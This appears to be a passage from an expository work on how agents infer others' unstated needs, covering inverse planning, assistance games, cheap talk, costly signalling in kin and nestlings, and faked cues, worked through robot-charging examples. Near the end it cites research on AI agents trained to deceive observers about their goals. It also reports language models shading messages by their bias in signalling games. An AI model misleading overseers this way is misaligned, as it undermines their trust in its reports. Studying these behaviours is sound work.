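Crockford and colleagues had earlier found that wild chimpanzees gave more warning calls about a snake when nearby group members did not know about it. Like the infants who warned an adult about a hidden object, the chimpanzees informed those who lacked the information, and no food was at stake. Townrow and Krupenye point out that the callers may have been responding to others' behaviour or to their own alarm. If those explanations are wrong, the calls are better evidence of unprompted help than the bonobos' pointing, because a chimpanzee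 that has already seen the snake can avoid it without calling.

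## How an unstated need is inferred

The chimpanzees that chose the right tool for a partner must have used what they could see to infer what the partner lacked. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to specify how an observer could do this. Some of their methods start from another agent's choices, and others from its circumstances. The difference matters most when the other agent does not know that it needs anything.

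### Inverse planning

Planning starts with a goal and finds actions that would achieve it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and asks which goals would make them sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand one another's behaviour. The observer applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | a, e) = P(a | g, e) P(g | e) / Σ<sub>g′</sub> P(a | g′, e) P(g′ | e)

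Here g is a possible goal, a is the series of actions the observer has seen, and e is the environment, including any obstacles. P(g | e) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any actions. P(a | g, e) is the likelihood, the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal. The sum covers every goal g′ the observer is considering and makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

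To get the likelihood, the observer works out what an agent with each goal would do. Baker and colleagues assume that agents are noisily rational, which means that they usually take the best action but sometimes take a worse one. For a single action,

P(a | g, e) ∝ exp(β Q(a, g, e)),

where Q is the value of the action as a step towards g (less costly routes have higher values) and β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. If β is zero, the agent acts at random. If β is very large, it almost always takes the best action.

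Baker and colleagues compared this model with the judgements of 16 people, who watched a dot move through a maze containing three marked places and were told that it was an alien heading for one of them. The animation stopped partway, and they rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. Some mazes had a wall with a gap. When the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the place that the gap offered a shortcut to. People inferred much less from the same path when the wall had no gap.

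The best version of the model, which let the alien occasionally change its goal, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ratings, but a crude rule that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path and judged what the alien had been aiming for earlier. The correlation was 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule. The clearest evidence for inverse planning comes from paths whose latest step was ambiguous but whose earlier steps were not. People judged these using the whole path, as the model predicts and the crude rule does not.

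These correlations show that the model's inferences about goals are similar to people's, but they don't show whether either are correct. The mazes also had only three possible goals, each marked with a letter. A helper outside the laboratory has to think of the possibilities itself, and it cannot infer that an axle is jammed if it never considers that possibility, however much evidence it has.

Artificial agents can use the same rule while they work. In Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, a simulated cook infers from a partner's last move which job the partner has taken on, such as chopping or serving. It starts by treating all jobs as equally likely, and it gives even unlikely moves some probability so that one odd move does not rule a job out. The cook uses this inference to avoid duplicating its partner's job, which is a different task from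 noticing that a partner is in trouble.

### Two detours past the charger

To infer a need, robot A can apply Bayes' rule to B's possible conditions instead of its possible goals. Suppose A starts with a belief of 0.2 that B's battery is low. On the way to the packing station, B makes a detour past the charger. A robot with a low battery does this with probability 0.7, perhaps to see whether the dock is free, and other robots do it with probability 0.1. A's new belief is

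(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.22 ≈ 0.64.

The detour is seven times as probable if B's battery is low, so it multiplies the odds of a low battery by 7, from 1:4 to 7:4. A second, independent detour raises them to 49:4, a probability of about 0.92. If B takes the direct route instead, the odds fall by a factor of three, because a robot with a low battery takes that route with probability 0.3 and other robots with probability 0.9. The table combines these beliefs with the earlier thresholds for helping and asking.

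| What A has seen | Belief that B's battery is low | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.200 | Ask first |
| One detour | 0.636 | Ask first |
| Two detours | 0.925 | Help unasked |
| One direct trip, no detours | 0.077 | Do nothing |

If unneeded help did harm worth 6, A should still ask after two detours, because the threshold for helping unasked would be 0.95. A third detour would raise its belief to about 0.99.

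The second detour is as strong evidence as the first only if the two are independent. If a fallen shelf has closed the direct aisle, every robot will go past the charger, whatever its battery level. A would then learn nothing about the battery from either detour. If A did not know about the shelf, it would become more confident with each trip for no good reason.

The probabilities also depend on how good a planner A takes B to be. If B has only the two routes to choose from, doubling β would change the probabilities of a detour from 0.7 and 0.1 to about 0.84 and 0.012, and a single detour would then raise A's belief to about 0.945. If A set β to zero, a detour would be equally likely in both cases and A's belief would stay at 0.2. An observer that overestimates others' competence will therefore treat their mistakes as stronger evidence than they are.

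### When the other agent is mistaken

The model that Baker and colleagues tested assumes that the agent can see its whole environment. They also sketched a more general version in which an agent's view of its environment shapes its beliefs, and it plans with those beliefs whether or not they are true. The observer then has to infer the goal g and the belief b together:

P(g, b | a, e) ∝ P(a | g, b) P(b | e) P(g).

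P(b | e) is the probability that an agent in that position would hold the belief. Baker's group later applied this approach to what people think others know.

Suppose A can tell from B's slow wheels that B's battery is low, but B drives straight past the dock. B may know about the battery and be continuing anyway, or its gauge may wrongly show a full charge. A robot that knows its battery is low drives past the dock with probability 0.3, while one that thinks its battery is full does so with probability 0.9. If one gauge in ten wrongly shows a full charge, the probability A assigns to B being mistaken rises from 0.1 to 0.25 after B drives past once, and to 0.5 after it does so again. The difference matters because a mistaken B may only need to be told about its battery, whereas a B that already knows would gain nothing from being told and might want A to take its bin.

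The computation needed for this kind of inference grows quickly. If B could have any of ten goals and could be right or wrong about each of five facts, A must work out what B would do under each of 10 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 320 combinations. Other methods avoid some of this work by training a network to predict other agents directly, or by learning which displays of emotion accompany which states.

### Judging others by one's own rewards

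A could also ignore B's choices and consider how it would fare in B's situation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) developed a version of this for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Many earlier methods made agents cooperate by giving each one access to the others' rewards, which agents outside a simulation can rarely observe. In this version, each agent instead saw only its own reward and what the others observed and did during training.

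The method has three steps. Agent A first learns a function f<sub>A</sub> that predicts its own reward from what it observes (o), what it does (a) and what it observes next (o′). It then applies this function to B's experience:

r̂<sub>AB</sub> = f<sub>A</sub>(o<sub>B</sub>, a<sub>B</sub>, o′<sub>B</sub>).

The result is the reward A would expect to receive in B's place. A then keeps a running total of these estimates, giving older ones less weight, and uses it in a social preference. A benevolent agent gains when the others' totals rise, while an inequity-averse agent loses when it is ahead of or behind the others.

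A running total covers only past rewards, so it can misrepresent how well an agent is doing. In a game called Clean Up, apples stop growing when a river fills with waste, and cleaning the river earns no reward. An agent that has just cleaned looks worse off than one that has just eaten, although apples will soon grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues therefore tested a version in which A adds to the total the future reward it would expect in B's position.

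In another game, Escape Room, three of five agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Agents that cared only about their own rewards never learned to pull the lever. An agent that had once left through the door could recognise the benefit when another agent did so, and the best self-referenced learners reached that total.

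In Clean Up, benevolent agents with access to true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the poorest of the five got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents that used self-referenced estimates and looked ahead collected about 12% fewer, but each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. In Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten, the best self-referenced agents doubled the total of purely selfish ones, and agents with true rewards did better still. Mohamed and colleagues think the reward model was weaker in this game partly because a penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what it learned.

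All these agents valued the same things, so an agent with a good model of its own reward also had a good model of the others' rewards. In another test, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued apples twice as much as the other three did. The self-referenced agents still shared more evenly than those with true rewards. But no method gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, so the test does not show how much harm a wrong estimate does when helpers try to respond to such differences.

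The method fails more clearly if agents gain or lose from different events. Suppose A draws power from a cable and has never suffered from a low battery. Nothing in A's experience would lead its reward model to rate B's low charge as bad, however well A can see it. People face a similar problem. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, it helped participants to see the same pictures as another person, presumably because most people react to pictures in similar ways. The couples studied by Eyal and colleagues had to predict tastes and habits, which can easily differ between two people.

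Inference was also harder when each agent could see only the area around itself, because A had to judge B's position from parts of the map it might never have seen. Inequity-averse agents that had cooperated well with a full view stopped cooperating, because their estimates of future reward led them to react to inequalities that did not exist. Benevolent agents that used the estimates to adjust how strongly they learned from each action, instead of adding them to their reward, continued to cooperate.

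Unlike inverse planning, self-reference does not require B to act sensibly. If B is stuck in a corner and driving in circles, A can still estimate how bad it would be to be there. But Mohamed and colleagues used these estimates only in training. The finished agents acted on their own observations, and the experiments did not test whether the agents could recognise an individual's unexpected need.

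### Assistance games

Unlike the observer in inverse planning, who only watches, a helper also acts, and this may change how the agent it helps behaves. An assistance game models this situation with a person and an assistant who share a reward, although only the person knows what the reward depends on. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

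At each step t, the person takes an action a<sup>H</sup>, the assistant takes an action a<sup>R</sup>, and both receive the reward R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ). Here s is the state of the world and θ represents what the person wants. They try to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ<sup>t</sup> R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sup>H</sup><sub>t</sub>, a<sup>R</sup><sub>t</sub>; θ),

where γ sets how much later rewards count. The assistant cannot observe θ, but its own success depends on it, so it has a reason to find out what the person wants and to be careful while it is unsure. The choice between helping, asking and doing nothing is a very small assistance game in which θ is whether B needs help.

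Larger games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the computer game Minecraft, where a person builds a house and the assistant does not know what it should look like. There were more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong.

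Their own method infers the goal and chooses actions in separate steps. A network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible plans. With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate the expert. It also learned from corrections, and would remove similar blocks after a participant broke one or two misplaced ones.

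Training the assistants required a simulated person. Simulations that acted almost optimally, including one that approximated the noisy rationality in Baker's model, built much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. The best assistants were trained with a simulation that combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Noisy rationality may therefore describe judgements about dots in a maze better than it describes how people build houses.

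Watching someone work may not be enough to infer what they need, even if they act perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person may want a tall shape, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a low shape, which needs a block at the side and nothing more on top of the stack. Someone who wants the tall shape could place either block next, but someone who wants the low shape must start with the side. If the person places a block at the side, the robot therefore cannot tell from that move alone which shape they want.

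Suppose the person wants the low shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is thinking only about the task will expect this move with probability 1 if the goal is the low shape and 1/2 if it is the tall one. If b is its prior belief in the low shape, its new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2, the result is only 1/3, so the robot puts the next block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side and also completed the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality.

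The robot can overcome this limit if the person chooses actions partly to inform it and it interprets those actions accordingly. Someone who wants the tall shape does better to place a block on top, since only the tall shape needs one there. A robot that expects this will infer from a block at the side that the person wants the low shape. In the class of games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, one round of such reasoning is enough to reveal the goal.

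With this solution, the need is no longer purely unstated, because the person communicates it implicitly through the block at the side. The solution can also fail if the person isn't thinking about the robot. Someone who wants the tall shape and happens to begin at the side may get the low one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that others have raised this kind of worry, but argue that people still have more control over the outcome when robots interpret their actions as informative.

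When two agents interact repeatedly, they can also learn what each other's actions mean. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the person's preference may change every round. The assistant sees what the person does, responds, and then learns how much reward the two received. Even with ten possible preferences and four actions for each player, there are 4<sup>10</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup>, or about 268 million, pairs of strategies.

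Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms that eventually bring the pair's average reward to at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This limit comes from the hardest games, so a pair may do much better in an ordinary one. The results require both players to learn in a suitable way and the assistant to find out after each round how well it went, so they don't cover a helper that never discovers whether its help was useful.

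### Behaviour that fits many explanations

If robot B goes past the charger, it may want to recharge or to get a bin from the next shelf. A could tell which by watching where B goes after someone moves the charger. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a deeper problem that more observation does not solve.

Armstrong and Mindermann represent an agent as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which records what the agent wants, and p is a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The pair explains π, the agent's behaviour in every possible situation, if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, since a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

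For example, B may drive past the dock because it wants to deliver its bin and plans well, or because it wants to recharge but plans badly. It could even want to be late but choose actions that defeat that goal, so that it arrives on time. If A knows only what B does, even in every possible situation, A cannot tell which explanation is right, although they call for different help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems, does not work here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Very simple pairs include an agent that wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, and an agent that wants to do exactly what it does at each moment. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost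 nothing to the program's length. An agent that competently pursues a goal is therefore about as simple as one that wants the opposite and always chooses what it likes least.

A realistic account of a person is probably more complex than these absurd ones, because it has to specify many biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples rather than a proof. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which it cannot get from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they presumably share such assumptions.

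The result shows that the inferred need depends on assumptions as well as evidence, not that inferring needs is hopeless. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and A's calculation about the detours gave a definite answer because A adopted it. If the same engineers built both robots, A may also know how B plans, which would rule out most of the strange explanations. But a helper with a wrong assumption can become more confident as it watches.

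Asking B does not avoid the problem entirely, because B's answer is also behaviour. The same answer could come from a planner that honestly reports what B wants or from one that always reports the opposite. A must assume something about how B's messages relate to B's needs before it can learn from them.

### Needs that leave no trace in behaviour

Inverse planning works when a need affects what an agent chooses to do. If B's gauge wrongly shows a full battery, B will choose the same routes as a fully charged robot, so its choices will contain no evidence that it needs to recharge. Its wheels may slow, but by then it may be too late to reach the dock.

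An observer that wrongly assumes the gauge works will be misled. In the table, one direct trip lowered A's belief from 0.2 to 0.077, just below the threshold of 0.083 for asking. A would therefore leave B alone because B had acted like a robot with plenty of charge. Suppose instead A assumes that one gauge in ten wrongly shows a full battery. A robot with a low battery then takes the direct route with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, and A's belief falls only to about 0.091, which is high enough to justify asking if B's answer can be trusted.

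But B will answer that its battery is full, so A would do better to ask something B does know, such as when it last charged.

With that answer, A could work out the need from the situation. Suppose robots like B can travel 12 km on a full charge, and B has travelled 10.5 km since it last charged and has 2 km to go. B will stop half a kilometre short, and A can predict this even if B is driving normally. To do so, A must know where B is going and what robots like B need to get there, and it must estimate B's remaining charge itself rather than use B's estimate.

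In the study by Hepach and colleagues, the toddlers who put back the fallen toy cow appear to have reasoned similarly. They could have used inverse planning to infer the adult's goal, but not to learn that the cow had fallen.

Self-reference could also reveal such a need, because A would evaluate B's situation instead of B's choices. However, the agents in the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues judged each other using the other agent's observations. If A did the same, it would repeat the error in B's gauge, so it would have to apply its reward model to its own view of B.

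In assistance games, another approach, the reward depends on what the person wants rather than on what the person notices. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training coding assistants against tests that the programmer cannot see, which would give the assistants a reason to look for bugs the programmer has missed. The researchers have not yet built such an assistant, and someone would still have to write tests that correctly represent what programmers want.

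A helper that knows what a kind of agent needs can still be wrong about a particular agent. Someone may have fitted B with a larger battery, or B may intend to stop after 1 km and hand its bin to another robot. When A concludes that B has overlooked a need, it also assumes that B has made a mistake rather than pursued some other goal. Armstrong and Mindermann say that observation cannot supply this kind of assumption. A can reduce the risk by telling B its conclusion before acting on it. B can then recharge if the gauge is faulty, or carry on if A has misunderstood the plan.

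## Whether a stated need can be believed

When A tells B its conclusion and waits for a reply, it relies on B to answer honestly. B would do so if the two shared a reward, as in an assistance game. But if the robots belonged to different companies and shared one charging dock, B could gain by overstating its need, and A would have to decide how much of B's claim to believe.

### Cheap talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, commits nobody to anything and cannot be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much a well-informed sender can convey through cheap talk when the receiver's action affects both agents. They found that the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and conveys more when their interests are closer.

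Suppose B needs the dock for anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes, with every length equally likely. B knows how long it needs, and A decides how long to let it charge. A prefers to give B exactly the time it needs, while B prefers to get six minutes more than it needs. Each robot's loss is the square of the difference between the time B gets and the time that robot prefers.

If A believed B's exact figure, B would add six minutes to it. If A then subtracted six minutes, B would add twelve. However much A subtracts, B gains by adding more, so B cannot credibly give an exact figure.

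B can credibly state its need roughly. Suppose it says "short" if it needs less than 18 minutes and "long" otherwise. A responds with the middle of the range, which is 9 minutes for "short" and 39 for "long". A robot that needs exactly 18 minutes would like 24, and it does equally well with either message because 9 and 39 are both 15 minutes away from 24. Robots that need less do better with "short" and robots that need more do better with "long", so none gains by lying.

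For the general rule, measure time in hours and call the extra time that B wants its bias, b, which here is 0.1. As Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the solution, each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, and if there are N ranges, the lowest has length

(1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N.

With two ranges and b = 0.1, the formula gives 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes. With three ranges the result would be negative, so B cannot convey anything finer than "short" or "long". For two ranges the formula is (1 − 4b)/2, which is positive only if b is below 1/4, so B's messages convey nothing if it wants more than 15 extra minutes.

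For example, suppose B's bias is 20 minutes. Without any information, A would give B 30 minutes. Even if B needs no charge, it would like 20 minutes, which is closer to 30 than to 0, so it would rather leave A uninformed than admit that it needs none. The same limits apply in reverse to an agent that wants less help than others would give it, such as someone too proud to admit how badly he is doing.

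In laboratory versions of this game, people often reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the same in eight language models. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1, was told how it and a receiver would be scored, and sent one message. The models usually reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.12, their messages scored 0.815 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), compared with 0.183 for the most informative equilibrium. These averages leave out one model that often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

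However, the receiver in this experiment had learned how the messages related to the truth, so it could subtract the bias, and being vague would not have helped the sender. The models might behave differently where vagueness does help. A less careful receiver could also believe the inflated figures. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls this credulity, where receivers trust messages too much even though they know the sender's incentives.

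An unreliable channel can sometimes convey more than a reliable one. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that in the standard example a small chance of error can improve the outcome for almost every size of bias. It also describes a case from Roger Myerson in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and releases it in only one of two situations. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows which situation it is. If it doesn't, the receiver can't be sure, because the pigeon may have got lost. With a reliable messenger, silence would reveal the other situation, and the sender would have a reason to lie.

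### Paying to ask

A request may be more believable if making it puts the sender at a disadvantage. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that when sender and receiver have conflicting interests, a signal must handicap the sender to be reliable. In 1991 John Maynard Smith applied this idea to relatives with the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Johnstone and Grafen extended in 1992. According to the story behind the name, Sidney lay wounded at the battle of Zutphen and gave his water to a comrade whose need was greater. In a recording for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith explains that in his version the other soldier is Sidney's brother, so Sidney has a stake in his survival.

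Bergstrom and Lachmann (1997), in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?*, analyse an additive version, in which the sender simply subtracts the cost of the request from its payoff. A donor has a flask of water that guarantees a payoff of 1 to whoever drinks it. The recipient knows whether it is needy, and the donor doesn't. Suppose that:

- the recipient is needy with probability 0.75;
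- going without water costs the recipient 0.8 if it is needy and 0.4 if it is healthy;
- giving the water away costs the donor 0.3; and
- their relatedness is 0.5, so each counts half of the other's payoff along with all of its own.

Biologists call the sum of one's own payoff and this share of the other's an inclusive payoff. A donor that gives to a needy recipient gains 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 through its relative and loses 0.3 itself, so it does better to give. If the recipient is healthy, the donor would gain only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the same loss, so it does better to keep the water.

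A healthy recipient still wants the water. It would gain 0.4 directly and lose 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 through the donor, a net gain of 0.25. If requests were free, it would claim to be needy. A needy recipient would gain 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. For requests to be honest, they must therefore cost at least 0.25, to deter the healthy, and no more than 0.65, so that the needy still make them. The smallest cost that works is 0.25. (At exactly 0.25 a healthy recipient gains nothing either way, and the model assumes it stays silent.)

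If needy recipients pay 0.25 to ask and the donor gives only to those who ask, the average payoffs before counting relatedness are

recipient: 0.75 × (1 − 0.25) + 0.25 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7125,

donor: 0.75 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.25 × 1 = 0.775.

The donor's inclusive payoff is then 0.775 + 0.5 × 0.7125 ≈ 1.13, and the recipient's is 0.7125 + 0.5 × 0.775 = 1.10.

If the donor always gives and nobody asks, the donor gets 0.7 and the recipient gets 1. The donor's inclusive payoff is then 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.20, and the recipient's is 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35.

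If the donor can perceive need without lowering its own payoff, it gives only to needy recipients, and no recipient has to lower its payoff by making a request. The donor still gets 0.775 on average, while the recipient gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. The inclusive payoffs are 0.775 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.225 for the donor and 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.775 = 1.2875 for the recipient.

| How the donor decides | Donor's inclusive payoff | Recipient's inclusive payoff |
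|---|---|---|
| Gives only after a costly, honest request | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Always gives | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Perceives need at no cost | 1.23 | 1.29 |

Both do worst when the recipient must sacrifice something to make a request, although such requests give the donor the same information as perception does. Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that this can happen even with the smallest sacrifice that keeps requests honest. The size of that sacrifice depends on how much a healthy recipient would gain by lying, not on how many recipients are healthy. If only one in a hundred were healthy, needy recipients would still each have to give up 0.25 to distinguish themselves from that one.

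Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. If the donor gives only to those who ask, a needy recipient that stays silent saves 0.25 but loses water worth 0.65. If recipients ask only when needy, a donor that also gives to silent ones wastes water on the healthy. To end the signalling, both would have to switch together, but a recipient cannot announce that it has stopped signalling, because the donor takes silence to mean that the recipient is healthy.

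The result changes if only a quarter of recipients are needy, because a donor without information would then never give. Costly requests would raise the recipient's inclusive payoff from 1.00 to 1.10 and lower the donor's only slightly, from 1.250 to 1.244. But the problem also arises in games with more than two conditions. In Johnstone and Grafen's version, each player's payoff without the water is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that both players would do better without signalling whenever their relatedness was below about 0.816, which includes parents with their offspring and full siblings.

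In this game, perceiving need gains the donor only 0.025 more than always giving, because it prevents a net loss of 0.1 in the quarter of cases where the recipient is healthy. If looking reduced the donor's payoff by more than that, the donor should give without looking. It should also do so if it would overlook more than a third of needy recipients, even if it never mistook a healthy one for needy. The recipient would prefer a donor that couldn't tell needy recipients from healthy ones, since the recipient would then get water even when healthy.

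### Begging in nestlings

These ideas can be tested in young birds, which stretch up, gape and call when a parent brings food. The parent has to decide which chick to feed. Each chick has a reason to exaggerate, because an extra meal benefits it more than it benefits the parent, which has other chicks to feed. If begging stays honest because it harms the chick that begs, that harm should be substantial.

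Begging does not seem to use much energy. Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998), in *Signaling among relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, note that evidence of this had led some researchers to doubt whether costly signalling could explain begging. They argue that begging can be honest even if it uses little energy. They found that honest signals in the Sir Philip Sidney game can be free under very general conditions, and that both players do better with these signals than with the solutions earlier researchers had considered.

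Those earlier solutions assumed that signallers in different conditions always send different signals. Lachmann and Bergstrom (1998), in *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel*, dropped this assumption. Like B with its "short" and "long", a chick might honestly signal that it is hungry but not exactly how hungry. With only two conditions, a request that does the signaller no harm to make is honest if a healthy recipient has nothing to gain by lying. For instance, if a healthy recipient lost 0.1 instead of 0.4 by going without water, it would gain less by taking the water than it lost through the donor (0.15).

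The energy measurements are therefore evidence against the idea that chicks are honest because begging is exhausting. They don't rule out that other harms, such as attracting predators with the noise, keep chicks honest. They also don't show that begging is honest, because chicks could beg with little effort even if parents learned nothing from it. To test honesty directly, researchers would have to compare how hard chicks beg with how much they would benefit from being fed.

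### Making lies expensive

Penalizing false requests can keep requests honest without any loss to recipients that ask truthfully. Suppose the donor could check afterwards whether the recipient had been needy, and impose a penalty of at least 0.25 on a recipient that had lied. Healthy recipients would then have no reason to ask. If checking reduced no one's payoff, the inclusive payoffs would be 1.23 and 1.29, the same as with perception. A donor that checked a random quarter of requests would need a penalty of at least 1.

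Somebody still has to find out whether the need was real, which is a kind of perception. But they can do it later, and they don't have to do it every time. For example, A could believe B's requests all day and read B's charge log in the evening.

B might also show A the log with its request. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach developed by Grossman and Milgrom, in which agents can withhold information but cannot falsify it. A robot that needed the dock for the full 60 minutes would show its log. A would then assume that any robot that hid its log needed less, which would give a robot that needed 59 minutes a reason to show its log too. The same reasoning applies to each shorter need, so if B didn't show its log, A would conclude that B needed nothing. This doesn't work if B's log is wrong or if B can't show it.

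Agents that seldom meet the same partner twice can punish liars by damaging their reputations. *Tit for Tattling* (Odouard and Price, 2022) models agents that meet a new partner in every round and leave a mark on each one for the next to see. It found that cooperation and truthful marks can support each other under three conditions: the norm must reward the behaviour it prescribes, observers must be able to mark agents for lying as well as for refusing to cooperate, and agents must make occasional mistakes. Without mistakes, everyone behaves alike, and the population is unprepared for new strategies that exploit it. The marks record how agents have acted rather than what they need, but robots could mark one another for false requests in the same way if somebody could tell that the requests were false.

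### Acting needy

If B's statements are unreliable, A may prefer to rely on B's behavior. But once A starts helping robots that move slowly, B has a reason to slow down on purpose, so slowness changes from a cue into a signal that B can fake.

Inverse planning is open to the same trick. In the earlier example, two detours past the charger raised A's belief that B's battery was low from 0.2 to 0.92, enough for A to help unasked. Suppose half of the robots with plenty of charge imitate robots with a low battery. A low robot makes two detours with probability 0.7² = 0.49. For the others, the probability is now the average of 0.49 for the imitators and 0.1² = 0.01 for the rest, or 0.25. A's belief after two detours is then

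(0.49 × 0.2) / (0.49 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

A's belief that B needs help cannot rise above one third, however many detours B makes, because imitators make as many detours as robots that really need help. If A cannot trust B's answers either, it must choose between helping and doing nothing. Helping is worthwhile only if A's belief is above 0.4, so A should do nothing, and the robots that really have a low battery lose the help they would have had if nobody had faked.

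Faked cues can even make both sides worse off than if the donor had not looked. Suppose needy recipients in the Sir Philip Sidney game show their condition involuntarily and lose nothing by it, while healthy ones can imitate them but lose 0.1 by doing so. A healthy recipient gains 0.25 from the water, so it will imitate. Every recipient then looks needy, and the donor gives to all of them. The donor's inclusive payoff is about 1.19 and the recipient's about 1.33, compared with 1.20 and 1.35 if the donor had always given without looking. Both are lower because the donor learns nothing from looking and healthy recipients still lose the 0.1. If imitating meant losing more than 0.25, healthy recipients wouldn't do it, and the donor would get the full benefit of perception.

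*AI Deception* (2025) describes artificial agents trained to mislead observers in this way, often by giving up some short-term reward so that the observer infers a false goal. Even an honest agent's needs can be hard to infer from its behaviour, which depends on the agents it deals with as well as on its own reward, as *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out. A robot that always stays clear of the dock when A is near may not need to charge, or it may expect A to push in.

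People also change their behaviour to qualify for help. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which some people worked less to get a subsidy for the underemployed. The paper models a regulator that pays people to choose a greener option, such as public transport, and pays more to those who would otherwise be reluctant. In each round, the regulator estimates a person's type from their past choices and offers the payment it has announced for that type. The person then chooses, with some randomness.

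In earlier models, a person could get a higher payment just by reporting a false type. Here the person has to keep acting like that type, and so gives up choices they prefer. For example, suppose a commuter values a bus trip at 2 euros more than a car trip, and her city pays people who dislike buses 3 euros per bus trip. If she only had to say that she disliked buses, she would gain 3 euros on every bus trip.

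If the city judges her by what she does, she must first drive to convince it that she dislikes buses. Suppose this takes 20 trips and costs her 40 euros. If people who dislike buses take the bus only half the time even when paid, she must do the same to avoid detection. She then gains 5 euros on half her trips and nothing on the rest, an average of 2.50 euros per trip, compared with 2 euros if she had been honest. At an extra 0.50 euros per trip, she needs 80 more trips to recover the 40 euros.

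Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a person can gain by such manipulation. The limit is lower when the types are harder to tell apart, presumably because an impostor has to pretend for longer. A regulator that is slower to recognise real need can therefore be harder to cheat. Simulations based on London travel data illustrated the effect. In the model, however, an impostor picks one false type and sticks to it. Someone who could drive for a few weeks, collect the payments and then take the bus every day would do better, unless the regulator kept watching.

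Perception can also make statements less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to receivers with some imperfect information of their own. She found that the sender may then reveal less, and in a wide range of cases the receiver's own information does not make up for the loss. A could therefore end up with a worse idea of B's need when it can partly perceive that need than when it relies on B's statement alone.

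### When a cue is harder to fake than a statement

Whether A should trust its observations more than B's word depends on what it observes, because circumstances are often harder to fake than behaviour. B can easily change its speed, but it cannot undo the distance it has driven since its last charge. If A estimates B's remaining charge from that distance, B can look needier only by driving further, which uses up charge and makes the need real.

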